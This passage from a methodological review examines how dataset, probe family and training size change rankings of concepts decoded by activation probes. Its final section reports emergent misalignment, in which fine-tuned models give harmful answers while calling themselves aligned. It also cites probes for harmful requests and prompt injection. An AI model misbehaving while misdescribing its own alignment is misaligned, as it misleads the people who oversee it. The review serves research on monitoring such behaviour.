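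The balance of labels in a probe's training examples can also affect its scores. Eger, Daxenberger and Gurevych (2020), in *How to Probe Sentence Embeddings in Low-Resource Languages*, used four yes-or-no tasks to compare seven ways of turning sentences into vectors. They trained probes on evenly split labels, then on labels split 1 to 5 and 1 to 10. The methods' scores under even and uneven splits usually had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 for detecting swapped words and for subject–verb agreement, but typically zero for the number of the subject and for passive constructions.

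This is a problem even for skeptics who accept only within-concept comparisons, since each correlation concerns a single property. But the zeros may exaggerate the problem. In their main analysis, Eger and colleagues set a correlation to zero if its p-value was above 0.2, which with seven methods means any correlation below about 0.55. If they did the same here, a zero means only that the agreement was too weak to establish.

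### Easy and hard negatives

Repeating or discarding negative examples at random changes how many there are but not how difficult they are. Choosing different negatives can change every score, including those that don't depend on label balance. Suppose 22% of the texts without B are so similar to texts with B that B's probe gets only half of them right. Its specificity falls from 95% to 85%, and its balanced accuracy falls to 90%, the same as A's, so any more of these texts would put A first.

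In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) measured how much the choice of harmless prompts matters when probing for harmful requests. They trained linear probes in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on English prompts and tested them on translations into nine languages. The easy version contrasted harmful requests with everyday instructions from an unrelated dataset. The hard version used XSTest, whose harmless prompts resemble harmful ones. Both versions had 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, so label balance can't explain the differences in AUROC.

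| Language | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The model seems to represent harmfulness almost as clearly in Amharic as in English on the easy version, but the probe is close to chance in Amharic on the hard version. Prompt length is one of the cues that help on the easy version, where it gives an AUROC of 0.69 by itself, compared with 0.53 on the hard version.

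The comparison is imperfect because the harmful prompts changed along with the harmless ones. Poor translation may also explain part of the result for Amharic, which had the worst translation score. It is a less likely explanation for Telugu, whose translations scored about as well as the Arabic ones but whose AUROC fell five times as far.

The layer with the highest English AUROC also changed, from layer 13 in the easy version to layer 23 in the hard one. A claim about where a network represents a single concept can therefore depend on the choice of negative examples.

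Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, found a similar drop when they changed only the negatives. The median AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when they compared each attack with the same conversation without the attack. If they had compared two concepts using easy negatives for one and hard negatives for the other, a gap of this size could easily have determined which concept ranked higher.

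### Syntax before semantics

Belinkov observed in 2021 that the effect of the probing dataset's size and composition was "not well studied". One of the best-known comparisons of concepts turned out to depend on the dataset. In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) claimed that BERT performs the traditional steps of language analysis in order, with syntax in earlier layers and meaning in later ones. This ranks concepts by where they appear in the network instead of by how strongly it represents them.

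They probed for eight properties, including parts of speech, dependency labels, named entities, semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether two phrases refer to the same thing). For each property, they trained a series of probes. The first saw only the word embeddings, and each later probe saw one more layer. The gain at layer ℓ is the improvement in the probe's score when it can also use that layer, and the expected layer is

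expected layer = Σ ℓ × gain(ℓ) / Σ gain(ℓ)

For example, if a probe gains 6 points at layer 2 and 2 points at layer 10, the expected layer is (6 × 2 + 2 × 10) / (6 + 2) = 4.

This design avoids several problems with comparing concepts. Doubling every score would double both the top and bottom of the fraction, so the result would stay the same. The measure also leaves out what the word embeddings already supply and what the full network never gets right. It put parts of speech first, followed by phrase types, dependency labels, semantic roles and coreference. A second measure, based on the weight a probe gives each layer when it can use all of them, produced the same general order.

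Tenney and colleagues called the work exploratory and noted that individual sentences can depart from the order. In "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", BERT's early layers classify "toronto" as a city. Later layers reclassify it as a sports team, after the network has identified it as what "he" smoked. Here, information about meaning helps determine a classification that is usually made earlier.

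The expected layer is also an average over test examples, which vary in difficulty. In *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021) studied one source of difficulty, context length, which they define as the distance between the first and last words that a probe needs to consider. For example, the context is longer when a verb is farther from its subject. For seven of the eight properties, they divided the test examples by context length and calculated the expected layer for each range.

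Dependency labels had a lower expected layer than named entities in every range. But when Slobodkin and colleagues tested only long dependencies (9 words or more) and medium-length entities (3 to 5), dependency labels had the higher expected layer. They trained each probe on examples of all lengths and varied only the test examples, so the reversal doesn't come from a change in the network or the probes.

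For example, suppose the expected layers are 3 for short dependencies, 6 for long dependencies, 4 for short entities and 7 for long entities. Dependencies have the lower expected layer at each length. But if 90% of the dependencies are long and 90% of the entities are short, the averages are 5.7 for dependencies and 4.3 for entities, which reverses the order.

Slobodkin and colleagues also gave pairs of properties the same distribution of lengths. Compared with the original datasets, this made one gap over 50 times larger (a change of 1.24 layers), made another 86% smaller, and reversed the order of some pairs. By varying the lengths for each property separately, they could produce 196 different rankings of the seven properties.

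That is a lot of rankings for one network, but seven properties can be ordered in 5,040 ways, so about 96% of the orders never appeared. For some pairs, the range of possible expected layers for one property lies entirely below the range for the other, so no choice of lengths can reverse their order. For other pairs, such as semantic proto-roles (for example, whether a participant acted deliberately) and the relation between two nouns, the ranges overlap.

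Equal lengths arguably make the comparison unnatural, because coreference often links distant phrases and a test set with only nearby ones leaves out part of what makes it difficult. Slobodkin and colleagues treat length as a mediator, meaning that the choice of property affects the expected layer partly through length. Comparing examples at their natural lengths shows at which layer BERT typically resolves each property in ordinary text, while equalizing the lengths shows how much of the difference remains once distance is no longer a factor. Both comparisons are meaningful, but only the second supports an explanation based on syntax and meaning themselves, and other differences between the examples could still be responsible.

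### Orders that hold in other texts and images

Some evidence suggests that the general pattern isn't specific to English BERT. De Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found roughly the same order in a Dutch model and in multilingual BERT. They also probed for parts of speech and dependency labels in two Dutch datasets with equivalent labels but different genres of text. The probes' layer weights were mostly the same in both datasets, so these within-concept results held when the genre changed.

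*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) reports a similar pattern in newer models, including Qwen, Gemma and Llama. It examines the geometry of the activations rather than training probes, and finds that words with a grammatical function, such as "the", stand out in early layers. The evidence for syntax in early layers is clearer than the evidence for meaning in late layers, which the paper describes only as a hint.

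The stable average for parts of speech also hides differences between them. De Vries and colleagues looked at the words that at least one of their 26 probes got wrong. For these words, noun scores rose quickly and then stayed fairly stable, verb scores kept improving for more layers, and adjective and adverb scores declined in later layers. A test set with more verbs could therefore make a later layer the best one for parts of speech, even in the same genre.

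Ramaswamy and colleagues show that replacing the whole dataset can greatly change the results. They explained a scene-recognition network once with ADE20k and once with Pascal. One method they used labels each neuron with the concept it responds to most. About half of the 123 neurons received very different labels with the two datasets. Neuron 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

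They also trained linear probes for 32 concepts on each dataset. The table gives the AUROC, in percent, for five concepts they picked at random.

| Concept | ADE20k | Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Ceiling | 96.6 | 93.0 |
| Rock | 92.6 | 82.8 |
| Pole | 89.0 | 79.3 |
| Box | 83.0 | 80.1 |
| Bag | 79.4 | 75.4 |

Nine of the ten pairs of concepts keep their order. The exception is poles and boxes, where poles first lead by 6 points and boxes then lead by less than 1. AUROC does not depend on label balance in the test set, so this reversal must come from the images or from the probes trained on them. The result is encouraging for large gaps, but five concepts are too few to estimate how often rankings survive.

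The probes' directions were far less stable than their scores. Across the 32 concepts, the average cosine similarity between the direction learned from ADE20k and the one learned from Pascal was below 0.1. Two probes can thus both score well on a concept while using almost unrelated directions, which makes it hard to treat either score as the strength of one particular representation.

To compare concepts with different base rates, Ramaswamy and colleagues used normalized average precision, which calculates precision as if every concept were equally common. The median was 7.6% for the visual concepts and 37.5% for the scene types they are supposed to explain. All five main concepts used to explain "bathroom", including "toilet" and "shower", were harder to predict than "bathroom". Base rates can't explain this gap, but differences in the images might, because the concepts and scene types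 came from different image collections.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. To measure the resemblance, they reset the network's final layer and retrained it on each dataset to reproduce the network's original predictions. The retrained layer matched 75.7% of those predictions on ADE20k and 63.7% on Pascal, which suggests that ADE20k is closer to the training data. That is a reason to prefer the ADE20k ranking of poles above boxes for claims about the images the network was trained on. The Pascal scores, which are almost equal for the two concepts, are more relevant to claims about images like those in Pascal.

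## Do rankings survive a different probe or more training data?

In the experiment by Ramaswamy and colleagues, changing the images alone reversed the order of poles and boxes. A ranking can also reverse when the texts and labels stay the same but the researcher trains a different kind of probe, or trains the same probe on more examples.

### One representation, two probe families

Suppose a representation has three activations, a, b and c, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Concept A is present when a is positive, except that a random 10% of its labels are wrong. Concept B is present exactly when b and c have opposite signs (exclusive-or). Each concept has a label entropy of 1 bit.

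The best linear probe for A assigns 90% probability to the label that a indicates. Its log-loss is 0.47 bits, so the usable information is 0.53 bits. B is the earlier same-sign concept with its labels swapped, so a linear probe again gets 0 bits. Whatever the probe's weights, its average output is the same on texts with and without the concept. A linear boundary can separate one of the four combinations of b and c from the other three, labeling 75% of the examples correctly. But any confidence the probe gains this way adds more log-loss on the remaining 25% than it removes on the 75%.

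A two-layer network can compute max(0, b − c) and max(0, c − b) and add them. The sum is 2 when the signs differ and 0 when they agree, so the network predicts B perfectly. It can't improve on the linear probe for A, because the errors in A's labels are random.

| Probe family | A, in bits | B, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.53 | 0 |
| Two-layer network | 0.53 | 1 |

Both rows are correct measurements of usable information, which always depends on the probe family. Someone using a linear monitor on the activations learns more about A, but the rest of the network has better access to B because the next layer could compute the sum above. Othello-GPT shows a smaller effect of the same kind, where a nonlinear probe closes much of the gap between "black or white" and "mine or theirs".

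### The case for strong probes and the case for simple ones

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues recommended the strongest probe available. That puts B first, but only because nobody added noise to its labels.

The usual argument for linear probes comes from Alain and Bengio, who reasoned that a deep classifier is trained to produce a final layer that a linear classifier can use. Critics reply that most networks aren't trained to make every concept linearly separable, so there is little reason to expect that they will. Some researchers defend linear probes on practical grounds. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) reports that nonlinear probes raised accuracy but left its conclusions unchanged. Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored above LLaMA2-7B, and accuracy still rose up to layer 20 and then fell. These results compare models and layers on the same targets, so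 they don't show that a ranking of two concepts would survive a change of probe.

A purely linear measure can also favor some concepts for reasons unrelated to the network. Nedumpozhimana, Kelleher and Thekkekara (2026), in *Analysing the Linearity of Linguistic Relations in Language Model Embedding Spaces*, compared 40 relations between words in three sets of embeddings. They joined the vectors of the two words in each pair and, for each relation, looked for a matrix that maps related pairs as close to zero as possible and keeps every unrelated pair at a distance of at least 1. The average error was zero for inflectional and derivational relations, which link different forms of a word. It was about 0.46 for encyclopedic relations, such as a country and its language, and 0.81 to 0.92 for lexicographic ones, such as a part and its whole.

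They observe that one-to-one relations tend to have lower errors, and simple algebra explains much of this. Suppose the list pairs "banana" with both "yellow" and "green", and "grass" with "green" only. Then the joined vectors satisfy

(grass, yellow) = (grass, green) − (banana, green) + (banana, yellow)

A matrix that maps the three related pairs on the right to zero must also map the unrelated pair on the left to zero, even if the vectors are random. A strictly one-to-one relation never creates this conflict. With one or two hundred related pairs and at least 600 numbers in each joined vector, a matrix could reach zero error even on random vectors. Nedumpozhimana and colleagues measured the error on the same pairs they used to fit the matrix, so the zeros are weak evidence that the embeddings encode inflection more linearly than they encode parts and wholes. Testing the matrix on new pairs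 would be more informative.

### Reporting the whole trade-off

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues (2020) argue in *Pareto Probing* against choosing probes for maximum accuracy or minimum complexity alone. Maximizing accuracy measures the information in the text, as Pimentel and Valvoda's argument implies. Minimizing complexity favors representations that only identify the word, because word identity is the easiest useful clue. Looking up each word's label in the training data gives 86% accuracy on English parts of speech and 68% on dependency labels.

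They propose training many probes and plotting each one's accuracy against its complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both simpler and more accurate, and these probes together form the Pareto frontier. They measure complexity in four ways:

- The rank of the probe's weight matrix is the number of independent directions the probe reads.
- The nuclear norm is the sum of the matrix's singular values. It works as a soft version of rank, which training can penalize gradually.
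- Label-shuffled complexity is the accuracy that the same kind of probe reaches on its own training data after the researcher shuffles the labels. It measures how much the probe can memorize.
- Fully shuffled complexity also scrambles the order of the words, so the probe can't use sentence structure to help it memorize.

The area under the frontier, which they call the Pareto hypervolume, summarizes each representation in one number.

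When probe complexity is measured by nuclear norm, fastText and a representation that encodes only the word's identity both beat BERT on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish at every level of complexity. In English, the word-identity representation does best with simple probes, and ALBERT, a relative of BERT, does best with complex ones. So the choice of probe can reverse the ranking of two representations even when the concept is fixed.

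Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues conclude that these tasks are too easy and turn to full parsing, in which the probe must find every word's head. On English parsing, the area is 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT also leads in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but fastText is slightly ahead in Marathi, 0.27 to 0.25.

Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues compare representations, and their method is harder to apply to two concepts. The frontiers of A and B cross, because A is ahead for linear probes and B is ahead once the probe can combine b with c. Which concept has the larger area then depends on where the complexity axis ends. If we plot bits instead of accuracy and the axis runs from 0 to C, A's area is 0.53C and B's is C − k, where k is the complexity at which B becomes readable. B has the larger area if k is less than 47% of C, and the researcher can make this happen by including more complex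 probes, which increases C. This example supports the advice from Pimentel and colleagues not to report the area without the curves.

### Four concepts at four probe sizes

Abdelwahab and colleagues varied the size of a linear probe for four balanced concepts. At layer 15 of Llama-3-8B, whether democracy or ambition ranked higher depended on the probe's size. Their results for the first and last layers show how poor and how good the agreement between probe sizes can be. The table gives test accuracy in percent.

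| Concept | Layer 1, 80 weights | Layer 1, 4,096 weights | Layer 32, 80 weights | Layer 32, 4,096 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 88 | 79 | 92 | 95 |
| Ambition | 82 | 81 | 88 | 92 |
| Investigation | 78 | 83 | 87 | 92 |
| Envy | 76 | 84 | 87 | 94 |

At layer 1, the larger probe reverses the order of all four concepts. At layer 32, democracy ranks first with both probes, and also with probes of 20 and 40 weights. It also ranks first at all four probe sizes in the last layers of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-0.5B.

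At layer 1, where the ranking reverses, the larger democracy probe is nine points less accurate than the smaller one. Each small probe uses a compressed version of the activations, so it is equivalent to some linear probe on all 4,096 of them, apart from a constant. A large probe with about 88% accuracy therefore exists, but training didn't find it. Overfitting is a likely reason, since there were only about 7,200 training texts for 4,096 weights. If so, the reversal reflects a shortage of training data rather than a difference in what small and large linear probes can detect. If we use each concept's best score at any probe size, democracy ranks first at layer 1 as well.

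Their tables allow 54 comparisons, one for each of six pairs of concepts at three layers in three models. In 26 of these, the same concept is ahead at all four probe sizes. This happens in 4 of the 18 comparisons at the first layers, and in 11 of 18 at each of the middle and last layers.

A probe's accuracy also depends on how it combines tokens. On the word embeddings of Llama-3-8B, a probe for ambition is close to chance when it uses only the last token, but 87% accurate when it uses the average over all tokens.

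### Codelength: what it costs to learn a concept

A probe's final accuracy doesn't show how much data the probe needed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure this by treating probing as a problem of sending labels. A sender knows the representations and the labels, a receiver knows only the representations, and the score is the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels. Their online code works as follows:

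1. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels as if all K possible labels were equally likely, at log₂ K bits each.
2. The sender and receiver train identical probes on the labels sent so far.
3. The sender uses the probe's forecasts to encode the next block, so each label costs as many bits as the probe's log-loss on it.
4. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat with larger and larger blocks until the receiver has every label.

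If a probe predicts well after a few examples, most of the blocks take few bits to encode, so the codelength is closely related to the area under the probe's learning curve.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's experiment on parts of speech in ELMo, using the probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. The table compares the real tags with the random tags of the control task.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags (%) | Accuracy, random tags (%) | Code, real tags (thousand bits) | Code, random tags (thousand bits) |
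|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word embeddings | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

On the word embeddings, the probe is more accurate for the random tags, but their code is 1.7 times as long. The probe can learn an arbitrary tag for every word, but it needs far more examples. Voita and Titov also tried a variational code, which transmits the probe's weights and uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values don't matter. This gave a similar result, with 163,000 bits for the real tags and 267,000 for the random ones. Training with this code also removes unneeded units, leaving 33 and 49 in the two hidden layers for the real tags and 214 and 137 for the random ones.

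Codelength was also more stable than accuracy. On the word embeddings, random tags had higher accuracy in 8 of 10 probe settings, but the real tags had shorter codelengths in all 10. Changing the random seed could reverse the accuracy ranking of ELMo's first and second layers, but not their codelength ranking. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) adopted the method because ordinary probe results depend so much on the settings.

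This stability holds for a limited set of similar probes. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the online codelength doesn't explicitly penalize complexity and depends on the learning algorithm. For concepts A and B, a linear probe would give A the shorter code however many examples it was trained on, while a two-layer network would give B the shorter code with enough examples.

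Comparing concepts by codelength also has the problems of other comparisons in bits. In ELMo's first layer, 207,830 coreference labels take 51,000 bits, while 203,919 dependency labels take 74,000. But the dependency task has 49 types of label, while coreference has only two. Compared with a code that treats all label types as equally likely, the dependency code is shorter by a factor of 15 and the coreference code by a factor of 4. The number of examples matters too, because the early labels take the most bits to encode. A task with 6,851 examples averages those bits over far fewer labels than the part-of-speech task, which has over 2 million.

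### Curves that cross as the data grow

*Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) plots a probe's loss on new examples against the number of training examples, n. Several measures can be read from this loss-data curve. An ordinary probe score is the curve's height at one value of n, mutual information depends on its height as n goes to infinity, and codelength is the area under it up to n.

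They give an example, closely resembling A and B, in which the curves cross. The label is the parity of some unknown subset of d input bits. One representation is a noisy copy of the label, and the other is the raw input. A probe can use the noisy copy immediately but never becomes more accurate than the copy. A probe on the raw input can solve for the subset exactly, but it needs somewhat more than d examples. The noisy copy therefore gives higher accuracy until there is enough data to solve for the subset.

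The order can also change at different points under loss and codelength. Suppose a two-layer probe for concept B predicts 50% until it has seen N examples and is perfect afterwards, while the probe for A has a loss of 0.47 bits from the start. B has the lower loss once it has seen N examples. But its codelength by then is N bits, while A's is 0.47n bits after n examples, so A still has the shorter code until n reaches about 2.1N.

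Whitney and colleagues found that the ranking of three representations of handwritten digits changed with the amount of training data. With 60 examples, the features of a variational autoencoder, a network trained to compress images, had the lowest loss. With 31,936 examples, they had the highest, at 0.13 nats compared with 0.10 for raw pixels, but their codelength was still slightly shorter than that of the pixels. The ranking of ELMo's layers also changed. With 461 examples, the word embeddings had the shortest code for parts of speech, and with 474,838 examples the first layer did.

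They propose two measures that don't change once there is enough data. Both begin with a target loss, ε, at which the user considers the task solved:

sample complexity = the smallest n for which L(n) ≤ ε

surplus description length = Σ max(0, L(n) − ε), summed over all n

In ELMo, with the target expected loss ε set to 0.1 nats, the first layer reached the target after training on about 238,000 examples, and the second needed all 474,838. The word embeddings did not reach it even with all of them. With 461 examples, the method shows only that every layer needs more, so it makes sense not to rank them yet.

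The choice of target loss, ε, can decide which of two concepts ranks higher. If ε is 0.5 bits, a probe reaches the target almost immediately for concept A and needs N examples for concept B. If ε is 0.1 bits, the probe still needs N examples for B but never reaches the target for A. Whitney and colleagues require a target that the input makes achievable, which rules out 0.1 bits for A, but a user who needs a loss that low would still be right to prefer B. Whitney and colleagues also acknowledge that all these measures depend on the probe and how it is trained.

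### Information that depends on what the probe has seen

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, make the amount of data part of the definition of information. They imagine an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a dataset d of N labelled examples. For a representation R and a concept T, the Bayesian mutual information is

I(R → T | d) = H(T | d) − H(T | R, d)

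The terms on the right are the agent's average log-loss on real examples, first without the representation and then with it. Pimentel and Cotterell choose priors under which the information is zero before the agent has seen any data. As N grows, the information approaches Shannon's mutual information if the agent considers the true relationship possible, and usable information for the agent's family of forecasts if it doesn't. The two competing definitions from earlier are therefore the limits of different agents' learning curves.

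Bayesian information can be negative. In English, BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa gave negative information about dependency labels when the datasets were small, because the probes overfitted the long vectors and predicted worse than label counts did. FastText already gave positive information with those small datasets, but ALBERT gave the most with the full dataset.

Pimentel and Cotterell argue that limiting the data is a better way to define ease of extraction than limiting the probe. This removes one arbitrary choice, but their agents are still networks with up to two hidden layers and a particular prior. They found that the learning curves for parts of speech were close to levelling off in three of four languages, whereas those for dependency labels were not. They say that dependency labelling may be inherently harder, or that the representations may encode it in a form that is harder to extract.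 Anyone who ranks two concepts by their learning curves needs other evidence to tell these explanations apart.

*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) compares three concepts that tie once probes have enough suitable training data but differ greatly before that. The concepts are whether a situation is high-stakes, whether a reply could harm a person, and whether a reply follows the user's instruction. Probes trained on the same kinds of conversation as the test set reached an AUROC of about 0.98 for all three. With training examples written by language models, the high-stakes and harm probes needed a median of 22 examples to reach half of their eventual gain, while the instruction probes needed 164. Instruction needed the most data in the larger models tested, and the smallest model's probes could not learn it.

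The slower learning curve for instruction-following is evidence that "follows the instruction" covers several things that the model represents differently, rather than that the model represents each of them weakly. For any single kind of conversation, the probes learned about equally fast, reaching half the gain with 7 to 11 examples of that kind. They differed in how well they transferred to other kinds. A probe trained on one kind of high-stakes situation had an AUROC of 0.98 on the others. For instruction-following, where the kinds included unjustified refusals and contradictions of a source, the AUROC was 0.80.

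### Ranking only where the probes agree

One cautious rule is to rank two concepts only if the choice of probe makes no difference. Before looking at the results, the researcher declares a set of probe families, a set of training sizes and a score. Then A outranks B only if

score(A; family, size) > score(B; family, size)

for every family and every size in the declared range, by more than the variation between training runs. If the order changes anywhere, the pair stays unranked. Like Blackwell's order, this one is partial.

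The range could include the four families that *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares: linear probes, probes on selected sparse-autoencoder features, probes that measure similarity to the average positive and negative example, and attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. The range has to leave out probes with no training data and probes with no limits, because concepts tie at both extremes if they are balanced and the text determines their labels.

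The main drawback is that many pairs are left unranked. The noisy concept A and the exclusive-or concept B have no order if the range includes both linear and two-layer probes. Abdelwahab and colleagues report standard deviations of up to 3, so suppose we require a lead of at least three points at all four training sizes. Only 13 of their 54 comparisons pass, and democracy leads in 10 of those 13. Adding another family or training size can only remove rankings from this list.

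Under this rule, any single probe can also block a ranking, even if it was badly trained. For example, democracy at layer 1 of Llama-3-8B loses its lead only because training failed to find a good large probe. Researchers can reduce this problem by tuning each probe properly, or by assigning a large family of probes the best result from itself or any smaller family it contains. Computing time is a smaller concern because probes need little of it. Software from Whitney and colleagues produces a loss-data curve in about two minutes on one graphics processor.

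Pimentel and Valvoda could object that weak probes estimate the information poorly, so disagreement from a weak probe is no reason to withhold a ranking. An engineer who has already chosen a linear monitor would object that only the linear results affect how well that monitor works. Both want a narrower range of probes, which the rule allows as long as the range is stated in the claim. In the worked example, it is correct to say that a linear probe decodes A better than B, and also that a two-layer probe decodes B better than A.

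Supporters of Pareto probing could rightly object that calling two concepts "unranked" when their curves cross discards useful information, because the crossing point shows which users should prefer which concept. Publishing the curves alongside the verdict would preserve that information. Whitney and colleagues suggest combining several learning algorithms. Averaging over probes in this way could rank every pair, but someone would have to choose the weights, and different weights could reverse the order of any pair whose curves cross.

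The skeptic's objection is more serious because all the probes in the range can share a bias. If one concept has easier negative examples, every probe family may score higher on it at every training size, and the ranking would pass the rule even though it came from the texts. Even democracy's lead in the last layers could partly reflect how its examples were written, since each concept has its own texts. Agreement between probes is therefore useful only after the researcher matches the labels and texts across concepts.

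## Which comparative claims about safety-relevant concepts are justified

Researchers differ widely in what they hold fixed when they compare concepts in language models. A ranking can fail because something besides the concept changed, or because the probe detects something other than the concept it is named after. Both problems affect recent results on deception, harmfulness and models' reports about themselves.

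### Harmful behavior and self-assessment

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehavior that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) produced it in Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct with six different sets of examples. They asked each resulting model 350 questions on sensitive topics, and another model rated the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. They separately asked the models to assess themselves, for example as aligned or misaligned.

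They then trained linear probes on the activations averaged over each answer. The probe for harmful behavior separated answers rated at least 3 from the rest with an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on the model and layer. The probe for self-assessment had an AUROC above 0.9 in all six models from layer 8 onward.

The scores don't support the conclusion that these models represent their opinion of themselves more strongly than the harmfulness of what they write, and Weckauff and colleagues don't draw it. The type of probe and the metric stayed the same, but the questions, the answers and the source of the labels all changed.

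The labels are probably the most serious problem. A self-assessment label comes from the answer itself, so if the model has just written "misaligned", the probe may only have to detect that word. The harmfulness label is another model's rating of a longer text, and answers rated 2 and 3 may differ little. The self-assessment test also used 500 answers for each question format, so the probe was probably tested on questions that were also in its training data.

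A fairer comparison would use the same activations for both concepts. Researchers could record them just before the model answers a sensitive question, then train one probe to predict whether the answer will be harmful and another to predict how the model will assess itself afterwards.

The models in the same study don't seem to use one direction for both harmful answers and "misaligned" self-assessments. The study supports this claim better than it supports claims about strength. In each model, the direction from harmless to harmful answers had a cosine close to 0 with the direction from "aligned" to "misaligned" self-assessments, and neither probe reliably predicted the other's labels. These results are weaker evidence that the two are independent, because almost any two unrelated directions in a space of 5,120 dimensions have a cosine close to 0.

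The models' behavior also suggests that a model can give harmful answers without identifying as misaligned. The model fine-tuned on security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 97% of the questions when given ten attempts at each. But when Weckauff and colleagues asked which of two AI systems it resembled, it chose the aligned one every time.

### Averaging accuracy over layers

Diera and Scherp keep much more constant when they compare semantic relations, because one probe classifies all the word pairs and every pair appears in the same three sentence templates. They summarize how well a model encodes each relation by averaging the probe's accuracy over all layers.

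This average combines how clearly a concept can be read with how many layers it can be read in. Suppose a probe for one yes-or-no concept is 95% accurate in 8 of 32 layers and at chance in the rest, while a probe for another is 70% accurate in every layer. The averages are 61% and 70%, so the second concept ranks higher, even though the model represents the first far more clearly in those 8 layers.

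The average is also sensitive to wording. When Diera and Scherp tested Llama 3.1 8B with a sentence template that wasn't in the probe's training data, average accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, but accuracy at the best layer held up.

They also used a sparse autoencoder to intervene on the activations, adding a relation's most informative features to pairs of unrelated words or removing them from pairs that had the relation. They measured the effect on the probe's predictions, not on the model's output. The table gives their results for Llama.

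| Measure | Antonyms | Hyponyms | Hypernyms | Synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy over layers | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| Accuracy at the best layer | 0.98 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Share of unrelated pairs that switch to the relation | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Standardized gain in the probe's margin for the relation | 1.88 | 2.97 | 3.07 | 2.14 |
| Share of predictions lost after removal | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.24 |

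Antonyms rank first on four measures but last on the gain in margin, where hypernyms rank first despite ranking last on average accuracy. It is therefore reasonable to say that a linear probe decodes antonymy best in these sentences, but to say "the model encodes antonymy most strongly", someone would need a reason to prefer those four measures to the gain in margin.

The experiment also lacks a baseline that uses only the words. Many English antonyms share a stem, like "happy" and "unhappy", so a probe might just recognize a prefix. Diera and Scherp kept the words in the training and test pairs separate, so the probe couldn't rely on memorizing particular words, but it could still learn prefixes. Running the same probe on the word embeddings would show how much of antonymy's lead existed before the model did any processing.

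Another of their tests shows that the probe relied partly on something other than the relation. They swapped the two words in each pair and changed the correct label to match, so a hyponym pair became a hypernym pair and vice versa. Accuracy on Llama fell from 0.89 to 0.65 for pairs that started as hyponyms, but only from 0.88 to 0.81 for pairs that started as hypernyms. A probe that had learned which word is more general should have done equally well in both orders.

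### One concept in several models

In *Concept Component Analysis*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared 27 concepts across three sizes of Pythia. Each concept is a contrast between two lists of words, such as verbs and their past tenses, or English words and their French translations. For each concept and model, they trained a linear probe on 70% of the words and measured the average entropy of its predictions. The entropy was typically 0.1 to 0.3 bits for the model with 70 million parameters, and mostly below 0.15 bits for the models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion. They interpreted this difference as evidence that larger models have more informative representations.

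The concepts, words and type of probe are the same for all three models, so this is a within-concept comparison. Its weakness is that it scores probes by the entropy of their forecasts, which measures how confident a probe is, not whether it is right. A probe that always gives one label a probability of 99% has an entropy of 0.08 bits. If it picks the correct label only 80% of the time, its log-loss is 1.34 bits, which is worse than guessing.

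Confidence can also rise with model size for a reason unrelated to the concept. The smallest of the three Pythia models has 512 activations per word and the largest has 2,560, but most concepts have only about 50 word pairs. With so many weights and so few words, a probe can fit almost any labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes on an image network for 148 concepts, using 100 images for each, and every probe classified all its training images correctly. Without a penalty on large weights, such a probe keeps getting more confident as training continues.

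Liu and colleagues' conclusion is still plausible. They could test it by compressing all three models' activations to the same number of dimensions and reporting log-loss on new words. Their data is a poor basis for ranking the 27 concepts against each other, because the number of word pairs per concept ranges from 4 for pronouns and their possessives to 228 for German and Spanish.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, avoids the problem of width by comparing models that share an architecture. Tsatsos trained probes for harmful requests on four base models, then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base, the developer's chat model and a reasoning model made by fine-tuning the base on DeepSeek-R1's output. On XSTest, the AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027, even though the direction from safe to unsafe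 prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees.

Tsatsos also trained a new probe on each successor, and all eight did slightly better than the base model's probe had done on the base model. The prompts, labels, number of activations and type of probe were the same, so this is good evidence that harmful and harmless requests like those in XSTest are at least as easy to separate in the successors as in the base model.

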